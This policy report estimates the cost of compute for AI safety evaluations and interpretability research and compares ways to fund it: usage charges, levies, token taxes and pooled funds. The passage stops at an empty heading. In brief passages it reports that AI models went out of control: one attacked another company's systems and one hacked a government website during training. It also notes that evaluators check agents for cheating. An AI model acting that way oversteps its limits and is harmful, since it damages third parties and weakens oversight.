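# Paying for the computing capacity used in AI safety work: usage charges, levies and pooled funds

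## What safety compute is and why it is short of money

Safety compute is the computing capacity that researchers use to test AI models for danger, study how they work inside, or do other research meant to make them safer. It runs on the same machines that companies use to build and sell AI. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, and the use of that capacity for a period of time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of the three to charge for because chips are physical objects, so an owner can keep people from using them and can measure how much each user takes.

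The usual measure of computing capacity is the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a type of chip first designed for drawing images.) Prices vary widely between chips, so a budget in GPU-hours is hard to interpret unless it names the chip. In mid-October 2026 the H100, an older chip from the market leader Nvidia, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Six weeks later the price of the newer and faster B300 was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

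This report uses the example of a country that wants 10,000 AI chips (GPUs) available all year to safety researchers who work outside the AI companies. With 8,760 hours in a year, this example facility offers 87.6 million GPU-hours.

Developers use compute for training and inference, and safety research needs both. In training, a computer processes large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. This takes more compute than any other part of building a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. A single run uses very little compute compared with training, but a popular model is run an enormous number of times.

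An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, so that people can judge its risks. Some evaluations test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026) that older methods checked only whether an agent asked to book a flight had booked the right one. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake, such as buying a second ticket, which the tester can find only by going through every step. The tester also has to repeat the task because agents do not behave the same way each time. Every run is inference, and using a second model to read the logs adds more.

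Interpretability is research into the internal workings of a trained model, and part of its compute goes into training. To build a set of interpretability tools called Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind ran text through Google's Gemma 2 models, recorded the activity inside, and trained smaller networks called sparse autoencoders to break that activity into pieces that a person can recognise as concepts. This took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, according to Google DeepMind (2024) (parameters are, roughly, the weights). The recordings filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, as much as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

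The next version covered every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and training more than a trillion parameters in all. Together, the tools have over 35 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model. InfoQ (2026) reported that covering more layers directly increases the compute and memory needed, and the engineers had to write special code just to keep that growth proportional. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are much bigger than Gemma, so giving one the same treatment would presumably cost far more.

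### Money, chips and access

The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says on its *About* page that it has £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. A research group can have one of these without the others.

The simplest kind of shortage is a lack of money, which more funding would fix. The institute's American counterpart has $10 million a year. If it spent the whole amount on H100s at October's transaction price, it could run about 417 of them all year, or about 105 B300s, with nothing left for salaries. The whole British budget, spent the same way, would rent about 3,700 H100s, a little over a third of the number in the example facility.

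Chips can also be scarce for people who have money. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (October 2026) describes cloud companies that want multiyear contracts with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. One start-up wanted just 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year.

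The market has since loosened, but unevenly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at the end of November. Contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% that month, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. He has a financial interest in this, because his companies both rent out compute and look for more of it. If he is right, the example facility would be expensive as a single block of 10,000 chips and much cheaper as three or four smaller ones. Most evaluations could run on the smaller blocks, because inference does not usually need thousands of chips working in step,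 but large training experiments would need the single block.

Money therefore only partly solves the shortage of chips, and how long the funding is committed also matters. A funder that can promise payments for several years can sign the contracts suppliers now demand more easily than one that waits for a new budget each year, even if the yearly sum is the same.

Renting hardware doesn't give a researcher the weights of a closed model, which its developer keeps private. Outsiders can use the Gemma tools because Google lets anyone download Gemma. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read the answers, which is enough for many evaluations but not for interpretability work like Gemma Scope. Developers have a serious reason to withhold weights. Trained models are easy to copy and hard to control, as Sastry and colleagues note, and a developer cannot take back leaked weights.

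Access comes from agreements or from law. The British institute has agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Independent evaluation firms are in a weaker position. The big developers can limit what these firms see or stop using them, Associated Press reported. A government could require access or make it a condition of something a developer wants, but that takes legal authority, which a bigger budget does not provide.

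### Why the market buys too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. What safety researchers produce is often a public good, although the GPU-hours they use are not, because each goes to a single user chosen by the owner. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so even developers that have spent nothing on evaluation methods can use it. A company deciding whether to fund such work weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefit, because the rest goes to its rivals and the public.

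AI models can also harm people who had no say in how much testing the developer did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A developer that counts only its own losses will test less than the people harmed would want.

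Safety experiments also take up GPU-hours that a developer could otherwise use to earn money, by serving paying customers or training its next product. Other research faces the same competition. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, and less than two years later it cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project, Hindustan Times reported. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research, according to people familiar with the matter. Safety research that doesn't lead to a product is unlikely to do better in competing for compute.

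Developers do pay for safety compute, sometimes generously. Google, for example, built Gemma Scope 2 and released it for free. Developers also have commercial reasons to pay, because a company that releases a dangerous model can lose customers or end up in court, and some safety research also makes a model more reliable and so easier to sell. The public-good argument therefore implies that there will be too little safety compute, rather than none. The argument is weakest for work that improves the developer's own product, and much stronger for methods that everybody can use and for independent tests whose results might delay a launch. It does not show how large the shortfall is.

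### Who pays now

Developers pay for their own tests. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted using independent evaluation firms to check their companies' safety practices.

Britain spends more than any other government on testing frontier models. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the UK government's 2025 spending settlement, and its £66 million a year is about $89 million at the exchange rate of late October 2026. That month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million ($161 million, as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The announcement gave no period for the money, so the full sum shouldn't be added to the annual figure. Spread over four years, for example, it would add £30 million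 a year, an increase of almost half.

The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, and the Associated Press still gave that figure on November 8. A bill in the House of Representatives would double its funding to $20 million. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

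Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's in July, Associated Press put it at about eight times in November, and converting the budgets at the October exchange rate gives nearly nine. These ratios don't measure the difference in compute, because both budgets also pay for staff, for whom companies can easily outbid a government, and the British institute has priority on public supercomputers on top of its £66 million. Money also doesn't explain every difference between the two. The American administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer.

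Philanthropists and corporate donors add smaller amounts. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, combines their support with public money. The UK government launched it with grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, for experiments that university researchers could not normally afford. According to the AI Security Institute, the fund was supporting 60 projects by February 2026, and new partners had brought its total to £27 million.

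Some donated credits are worth less to safety researchers than their face value. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Credits like these pay for inference on a closed model but don't include access to its weights, and the laboratory's main work is not the study of AI models.

### Charging the users or charging the industry

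Four mechanisms could provide more money or compute for safety work. A usage charge is a payment that rises with the payer's use of something. A levy is a compulsory payment set by law, which the payer owes even if it doesn't use what the levy funds. A pooled fund holds money or compute from several contributors and allocates it as a whole, as the Alignment Project does. A set-aside is a share of a developer's own compute that it reserves for safety work.

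"Usage charge" can mean either a fee that researchers pay to use the safety facility or a fee that commercial AI companies pay for the compute they use in their own business, with the proceeds spent on the facility. If a law imposes the second kind of fee, it is a levy that rises with use.

Charging safety researchers for compute would mostly recirculate grant money, since most of their funding already comes from governments and donors. The charge would also fall on people for whom the market already provides too little. If the example facility ran on H100s and charged October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the Alignment Project's entire £27 million would buy about 15% of one year's GPU-hours. A small charge might still be worthwhile, because researchers who pay something are less likely to book chips and leave them idle. A developer that brings in its own commercial model for testing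 can reasonably pay the full price. But to raise money from outside the safety budget, the facility would have to look to commercial AI.

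## Estimating the capacity needed and what it costs

A funder has to know how much money it needs before asking AI companies for it. The $100 million amendment for the American testing centre stalled over this question. A good estimate starts with a list of the evaluations and research projects that people want to run. The funder works out how much computing each will use and converts the total into chips only at the end. If the funder starts from a round number of chips instead, which is easier, nobody can tell whether the number is right.

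For an evaluation, the calculation is:

(tasks × attempts × models × cost per attempt) + human baseline + staff

Attempts are the number of times each model tries each task. The human baseline is the cost of having skilled people do the same tasks so that evaluators know how hard they are. The cost per attempt is the hardest part to estimate. It depends mostly on tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that developers use to measure and price a model's input and output.

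### What evaluations cost

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or roughly 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt.

The average isn't much use for planning because costs vary so widely. Running one agent through a single benchmark of research questions cost from $7.80 to $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Part of the variation comes from the models' prices. In September 2025, a million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination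 of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800.

Safety evaluators let models work for much longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested six models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in half of them it was told after each answer whether it was right. The total of 23,880 attempts was not much higher than the leaderboard's, but each attempt had a limit of between 5 million and 30 million tokens. If every attempt had reached its limit, the study would have used about 329 billion tokens, over 130 times the leaderboard's total. Many attempts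 stopped far short of the limit because the model either solved the task or kept giving the same wrong answer. A token limit can therefore be used to calculate the maximum budget, but a small pilot is the only good way to find out how far below that the real cost will be.

The institute's hacking tests allow even more tokens. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports, citing the institute's paper, that the best run with Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on a simulated company network, used 100 million tokens, took about 10 hours and cost about $80. That is about 80 cents per million tokens, well below the usual price of a top model, probably because an agent resends its whole history at every step and developers discount input that their machines have already processed.

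The formula and that rate give a maximum cost for a whole exercise. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 shorter hacking challenges. Ten models had each tried every challenge five times, for a total of 3,550 attempts (71 × 5 × 10), with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At 80 cents per million tokens, each attempt could cost at most $40, so the compute for all ten models would cost at most $142,000, or $14,200 per model.

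Staff can easily cost more than the compute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an independent evaluation organisation, measures the length of task a model can handle. Its staff launch six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several reviewers have to check whether the agent cheated. According to The Decoder, METR priced skilled labour at $150 an hour in another study. At that rate, three people working for two weeks would cost $36,000, two and a half times the cost of the compute for one model in the hacking example.

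Human baselines are expensive too. METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research problems with a limit of eight hours each. One pass by an AI agent takes at most 336 H100-hours, which would cost $840 at Hugging Face's prices. The human baseline took 71 expert attempts, which would cost up to $85,200 at $150 an hour. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for every later model, so it is fairer to spread the cost over several years, but they may still be tempted to skip it. The AI Security Institute has only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks in its measurements.

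A fund that could pay only for chips would therefore leave evaluators to cover much of their bill themselves. This may change as runs get bigger. In METR's labour-cost study, six models tried to improve highly optimised AI training code, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for each model. An evaluation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, all with that budget, would cost up to $5 million per model, and staff would be a small part of the total.

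### What interpretability costs

An interpretability budget has to cover recording a model's internal activity, training the networks that decode it, and storing the recordings in the meantime.

The clearest recent figures come from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder approximates part of a model's calculations using components that people can recognise more easily, and traces those components from layer to layer. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, which comes to $544 at $4 per GPU-hour. The recordings of the model's activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4, with some loss of accuracy.

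Nobody has published the full cost of building such tools for a frontier model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They had up to 30 million features (the recognisable pieces), against about one million in the Llama tool. The paper mentions a significant up-front cost that later studies share. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without special code, doubling the number of layers would roughly quadruple the computation, because each layer connects to all the later ones. Even Google trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest of its five Gemma 3 models. For the other three it used tools that cover one layer or four.

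The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, provides a rough basis for estimating the compute needed to study larger models. It used 15% of the training compute of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. That is around 45,000 H100-hours, assuming 8 trillion tokens of training text, six operations per parameter per token, and 400 trillion useful operations a second from each chip. If the same share held for a frontier model that took 50 million GPU-hours to train, building equivalent tools for it would take 7.5 million GPU-hours and cost $30 million at $4 per GPU-hour. The share could be much lower if researchers study only a few layers, or higher if they want cross-layer tools throughout. Failed experiments would add to the total, and published figures rarely include them.

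Storage should have its own line in the budget. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, the 110 petabytes of recordings used to train Gemma Scope 2 would cost Google $2.2 million a month to keep. Developers can avoid most of this cost by deleting the recordings soon after training, but then they have to make new ones for the next tool.

### Why the estimates move

Longer attempts cost more, but they are often worth it when testing for dangerous abilities. In one set of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the institute's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated how dangerous the models were.

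But extra tokens don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten times the usual limit added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, though that figure is uncertain because the set had only 12 problems. On a software-repair benchmark, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. It makes sense to check on a few tasks whether scores are still rising before paying for long attempts on all of them. Newer models also tend to gain more from a higher limit, so one that was adequate last year may now be too low.

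Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. Hugging Face estimates that running each part of the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight runs, and the lower figure may matter more for a safety case.

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of evaluation. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Evaluators benefit less than most users because they have to test the newest models on the hardest tasks. Cottier estimated that thorough evaluation still cost millions of dollars a year, and argued that it has to be funded early, before the same abilities become cheap enough for everybody.

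It is less clear whether longer tasks cost more than their length would suggest. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in METR's data that among the tasks that models solve, longer ones cost no more relative to the human labour they replace. A planner could then assume that a successful attempt at a 16-hour task costs twice as much as one at an 8-hour task, but a failed attempt can use up its whole allowance. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that METR's spending is also a poor guide to the lowest possible cost, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving.

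The tasks are getting longer. METR (2026) increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it lacked harder tasks. Each new task needs a baseline, and a single expert attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 at METR's rate.

Evaluators can save money by ending an evaluation early or running fewer tasks. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough and keeps going where they are still uncertain. According to Hugging Face, running a subset of the tasks cuts compute by a factor of 100 to 200 on older benchmarks of simple questions, with nearly the same ranking of models, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on agent benchmarks. A ranking isn't always enough for a safety evaluator, since a task left out may be the one that reveals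 a dangerous ability.

Anyone who takes costs from published results should recalculate them from token counts. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) had to do this for 58,197 leaderboard records because inconsistent cost accounting distorted comparisons between agents.

### The price of the example facility

At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, the example facility's 87.6 million GPU-hours cost about $350 million a year, almost four times the British institute's annual budget. Each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $87.6 million a year.

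Four dollars an hour is a reasonable middle figure for an H100. In June 2026 the British government valued an award of 160,000 GPU-hours at just over £500,000, according to DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026). That is about £3.1 per GPU-hour, or $4.20 at October's exchange rate. The award went to people building public-service tools, not to safety researchers, and the figure is the government's own valuation of time on its machines, not a price anyone paid.

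Commercial prices for the same chip depend on the seller and the terms. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 for capacity that customers prepay at Amazon. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses an average list price of $8 at the three big cloud companies. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* reports on-demand rates from about $2 to $12. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted rate for the newest chips at $5.45 in November. That is only half the late-November price of a B300, probably because the group includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

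| Basis for the price (2026) | Dollars per GPU-hour | Example facility, per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals, October | 2.74 | $240 million |
| H100, median advertised rate, October | 3.53 | $309 million |
| Illustrative price | 4.00 | $350 million |
| UK government's valuation, June | about 4.20 | $369 million |
| Newest chips, median posted rate, November | 5.45 | $477 million |
| H100, prepaid at Amazon, October | 5.97 | $523 million |
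| H100, list price at big clouds, September | 8.00 | $701 million |
| B300, late November | 10.85 | $950 million |

A customer who wants 10,000 chips for a year should be able to pay much less than the list price. The B300 figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the B300 is faster and finishes the same work in fewer hours. Prices can also change a lot within one budget year. The rental price of the B200, another recent Nvidia chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

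The $350 million covers rented chips that are available around the clock. It leaves out research staff, human baselines and large-scale storage. It also treats every GPU-hour as useful, and no facility manages that. If researchers keep the chips busy 80% of the time, each hour of actual work costs $5. (Buying the machines would replace the hourly price with the cost of chips, buildings and power.)

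Evaluations of the size published so far do not need 10,000 chips. At $4 per GPU-hour, the $142,000 hacking exercise corresponds to 35,500 GPU-hours, which the whole facility could supply in under four hours. The case for a facility this large depends on bigger projects. As an illustration, suppose that 20 models a year each get a $5 million evaluation, which takes 25 million GPU-hours in all, and that interpretability work on four frontier models takes 7.5 million GPU-hours per model. Together these would take 55 million GPU-hours, or 63% of the facility's annual capacity, and leave the rest for training experiments and work that nobody has planned yet. A real funder would ask research groups what they would run and then discount the answers, because people who don't expect to pay for something tend to ask for too much of it.

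### How a wrong estimate shows

The first sign of a shortage is often a queue, because demand for evaluations bunches up just before a model's release. The example facility offers 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and a $5 million evaluation takes 1.25 million, so it can't complete evaluations for three developers in the same two weeks even if all other work stops. Yet the 20 evaluations assumed above would use only 29% of its capacity if they were spread evenly over the year. If a funder buys only enough capacity for average demand, evaluations will queue before releases, but avoiding those queues means paying for chips that sit idle the rest of the time.

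Renting extra chips for the peak may be expensive. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a jump in the price of the B200. Releases are now so frequent that some of this could be coincidence, but a jump after one developer's release could easily come while another's model is being tested. A better way to cover the peak is to pause interpretability work, most of which has no deadline, when an evaluation is urgent and run it in quiet weeks instead.

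Sometimes more chips wouldn't help. METR's latest list of recent models it had not measured contained three, and METR gave limited capacity as a reason for such gaps. Its runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes weeks, so METR is probably short of people more than GPU-hours.

Lack of access to models is another bottleneck that can look like a shortage of compute. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on drug research, had each model make 60 attempts. The attempts with Qwen3-8B, whose weights anyone can download, took 5.3 GPU-hours on the researchers' own machines. Those with Anthropic's Opus 5 took no GPU-hours on those machines but cost $248 in fees to the developer. The example facility could run tests on open models itself, which would help METR, since it needs a host for them that keeps no copy of its private tasks. To test closed models, researchers need money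 for fees and, before release, the developer's permission. If the budget includes only GPU-hours, researchers could be left waiting for access while thousands of chips sit idle.

The operator can tell these cases apart by recording why each project had to wait. If most projects were waiting for chips, and this happened throughout the year, the facility is too small. If the waits cluster around releases, the facility needs better scheduling. If projects were mainly held up by missing staff or permissions, any extra money should go toward fixing those problems.

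## Choosing whom to charge and for what

The example facility needs about $350 million a year from commercial AI. American politicians proposed several taxes on AI and data centres in 2026, but most of them wanted the money for other purposes, such as creating jobs or helping communities near data centres. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that people are debating which tax to choose before agreeing on what it is for.

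For safety compute the purpose is fairly narrow. The charge has to bring in a modest, predictable sum every year, cost little to collect, and disturb the rest of the economy as little as possible. A tax that had to replace lost income tax, or slow down automation, would need a different design. O’Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, lists AI safety research among the causes that an earmarked AI tax could pay for. (Earmarking means binding the revenue of a charge to a stated purpose.)

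### Equipment, use and final consumption

A government can tax the AI chips and data centres that companies own, or it can tax their use, for example by the hour or by the token. Or it can tax only final consumption, which is use by people who want the output for themselves and not to produce something else. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing final consumption while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces.

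Their reason is a result called production efficiency, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. If a drug company uses AI to look for new medicines, a tax on that use may push it towards a less efficient but untaxed method, and the country gets fewer medicines for the same effort. A tax on the finished medicine can raise the same money without changing how the company does its research. By this reasoning, a government should tax a student's chatbot subscription but not the drug company's, and it should not tax chips, because companies buy most of them to produce something.

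Korinek and Lockwood see a better case for taxing compute in a distant future where AI systems consume much of what the economy produces, so that taxes on human consumption raise too little revenue. They also favour taxing rents, the profits beyond what investors needed to go ahead. A chip maker with few competitors may earn large rents, and taxing them wouldn't discourage investment. But rents are hard to tell apart from a fair reward for taking a risk.

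The analysis covers only taxes meant to raise revenue, not those meant to correct harms, including existential risks from AI. It is therefore a good guide to raising money efficiently, but it doesn't settle whether developers should pay for the risks they impose on others.

In any case, a safety levy that exempted business use would miss developers' training runs, which are never final consumption but are where many of the risks begin. Somebody would also have to distinguish business use from final consumption. Maryland has a 3% tax on many data services, and in February 2026 technology companies backed a bill to exclude services used as inputs to other taxable services. Talwani (2026) puts the change at $200 million in *Tech Cos. Pitch $200M Change To Md. Data Services Tax*.

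### Five charge bases

The charge base is the quantity that determines how much each company pays. There are five main candidates.

| Charge base | Who measures it | How companies can avoid it | Who probably bears the cost | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or data centres bought | Sellers, customs, the buyer's accountants | Buying abroad, or before the charge starts | Chip makers if chips are scarce, otherwise customers | New investment |
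| GPU-hours | Cloud companies and other operators | Faster chips, machines abroad | Whoever uses the compute | Training and long tests |
| Tokens sold | Developers, with checks by cloud companies | Under-counting, running an open model in-house | Mostly customers | AI use, especially of cheap models |
| AI revenue | Developers' accountants | Selling AI as part of another product, internal deals | Customers and shareholders | Services with low profit margins |
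| Shares among named developers | The regulator | Staying below the size limit | Mostly shareholders | Growing past the limit |

The company that pays a charge can often pass the cost on. How much depends on whether buyers or sellers can more easily change what they do. When chips are scarce, sellers already charge as much as customers will pay, so they have to absorb most of a tax on purchases. When chips are plentiful, the price can't stay below production cost for long, so customers end up paying the tax. One critic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* calls an excise tax on AI regressive because consumers would ultimately bear it.

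Chip purchases are well documented, and there are few big sellers. O'Neil points out that the United States already takes a 15% fee on sales of certain AI chips to China. The drawback for a funder is that chip purchases rise and fall. If companies halve their orders in a bad year, the revenue halves too, but the facility still has to pay for its machines.

A charge per GPU-hour follows actual use more closely. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether they use it for training or inference, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. But a flat hourly charge would favour companies with the newest and fastest chips. The charge could instead depend on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a chip performs, though these are harder to count. It could also rise when demand is high, like a road congestion charge. Any charge on use also makes safety tests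 more expensive, and if the law exempts them, companies have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research.

A charge could be based on electricity use, which is already metered and is a rough proxy for GPU-hours. Virginia has introduced an excise on data centres' electricity use, the first in the country according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). This kind of charge also falls on data centres that stream films or keep bank records. A company with its own power plant might escape it, unless the law requires a meter there too.

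Companies already report their revenue, but a company that runs its own AI products in its own data centre bills nobody for the compute. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) tries to solve this. It would tax data centre operators at a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts, the money a business takes in before it subtracts any costs. For the largest companies, the tax office would also calculate a minimum receipts figure by adding part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The company would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever was higher. If the costs came to $1 billion and the margin was 10%, a data centre that charged its parent company only $600 million would still pay tax on $1.1 billion.

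The proposal's size thresholds may be more useful for a safety levy than the tax itself. It suggests, for example, applying the minimum to operators with over $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. These thresholds cover large users of compute whether they own or rent their machines.

A charge based on revenue also misses AI that companies give away. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. According to PolicyRisk, the token amount is based on the fair market value of the tokens processed, so a company with a free chatbot could still owe money. However, every company would have to calculate both amounts.

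A charge on revenue takes no account of costs. A business that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit would lose 60% of that profit to a 3% tax and 1% to a 0.05% tax. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes on data centres above 100% of profits in some parts of the country.

The last option is for the law to set the total to be raised, define which developers have to contribute, and divide the total among them equally or by size, as New York does with its pro rata shares. A developer's fixed share stays the same when it sells another million tokens, so it has little reason to raise its prices, and its shareholders probably bear most of the cost. Equal shares are hard on smaller companies, though. If four developers split $350 million equally, each pays $87.5 million, which is a tiny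 share of Amazon's revenue but over a sixth of the revenue of a developer that takes in $500 million. Shares in proportion to size are fairer, but they need a measure of size, which brings back some of the problems of the other four bases.

### How a token tax would work

Irwin and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for charging by the token. They want to make up for income tax that governments may lose if AI replaces workers, not to pay for safety research, but a safety levy on tokens would face the same practical problems.

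The tax is a percentage of what the developer bills for tokens. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the developer owes the government 10 cents. The tax applies only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. AI companies below a certain revenue are also exempt. The tax goes to the country where the customer is, so developers can't avoid it by moving a data centre abroad, and countries without AI developers still receive money.

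Developers count their own tokens, and they could tell the tax office that they sold fewer than they did. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the count in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays for the number of tokens that a model of its type typically uses, with separate rates for different languages.
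3. If that fails too, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model generates its output.

The first two stages don't work yet because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, a developer can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and many models produce reasoning tokens that an outsider can't see. Irwin and colleagues accept that for now an auditor would need the third stage, which developers are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets. The same rules would apply when the developer and the cloud company are the same business, as they are at Google, but the scheme would be weaker because the company would be checking its own figures.

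A company can avoid the tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, neither of which exists. The House bill charges a company that deploys an open model only if the company uses it to reduce workforce costs.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs because tokens are closer to the value of the work AI does. They expect a token tax to stay the same if a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, whereas a FLOP tax would fall by half. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall by half if the developer passed on the saving by halving its price.

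A fixed charge per token would avoid that, but it would raise the prices of some models by a much larger percentage than others. In September 2025, a charge of one cent per million input tokens would have added less than 0.1% to the price of Claude Opus 4.1 but 10% to the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much cheaper model. A percentage charge is fairer, but the tax office could then use the developer's invoices and would need to count tokens only if it suspected that the invoices were wrong. If business customers are exempt, the result is an ordinary sales tax on AI services, as Albrecht (2026) remarks about proposals of this kind in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.

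The biggest gap in a safety levy on tokens sold is that it misses training and internal testing, because developers sell no tokens during either. It would have raised nothing from the training run in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website.

### What $350 million is as a rate

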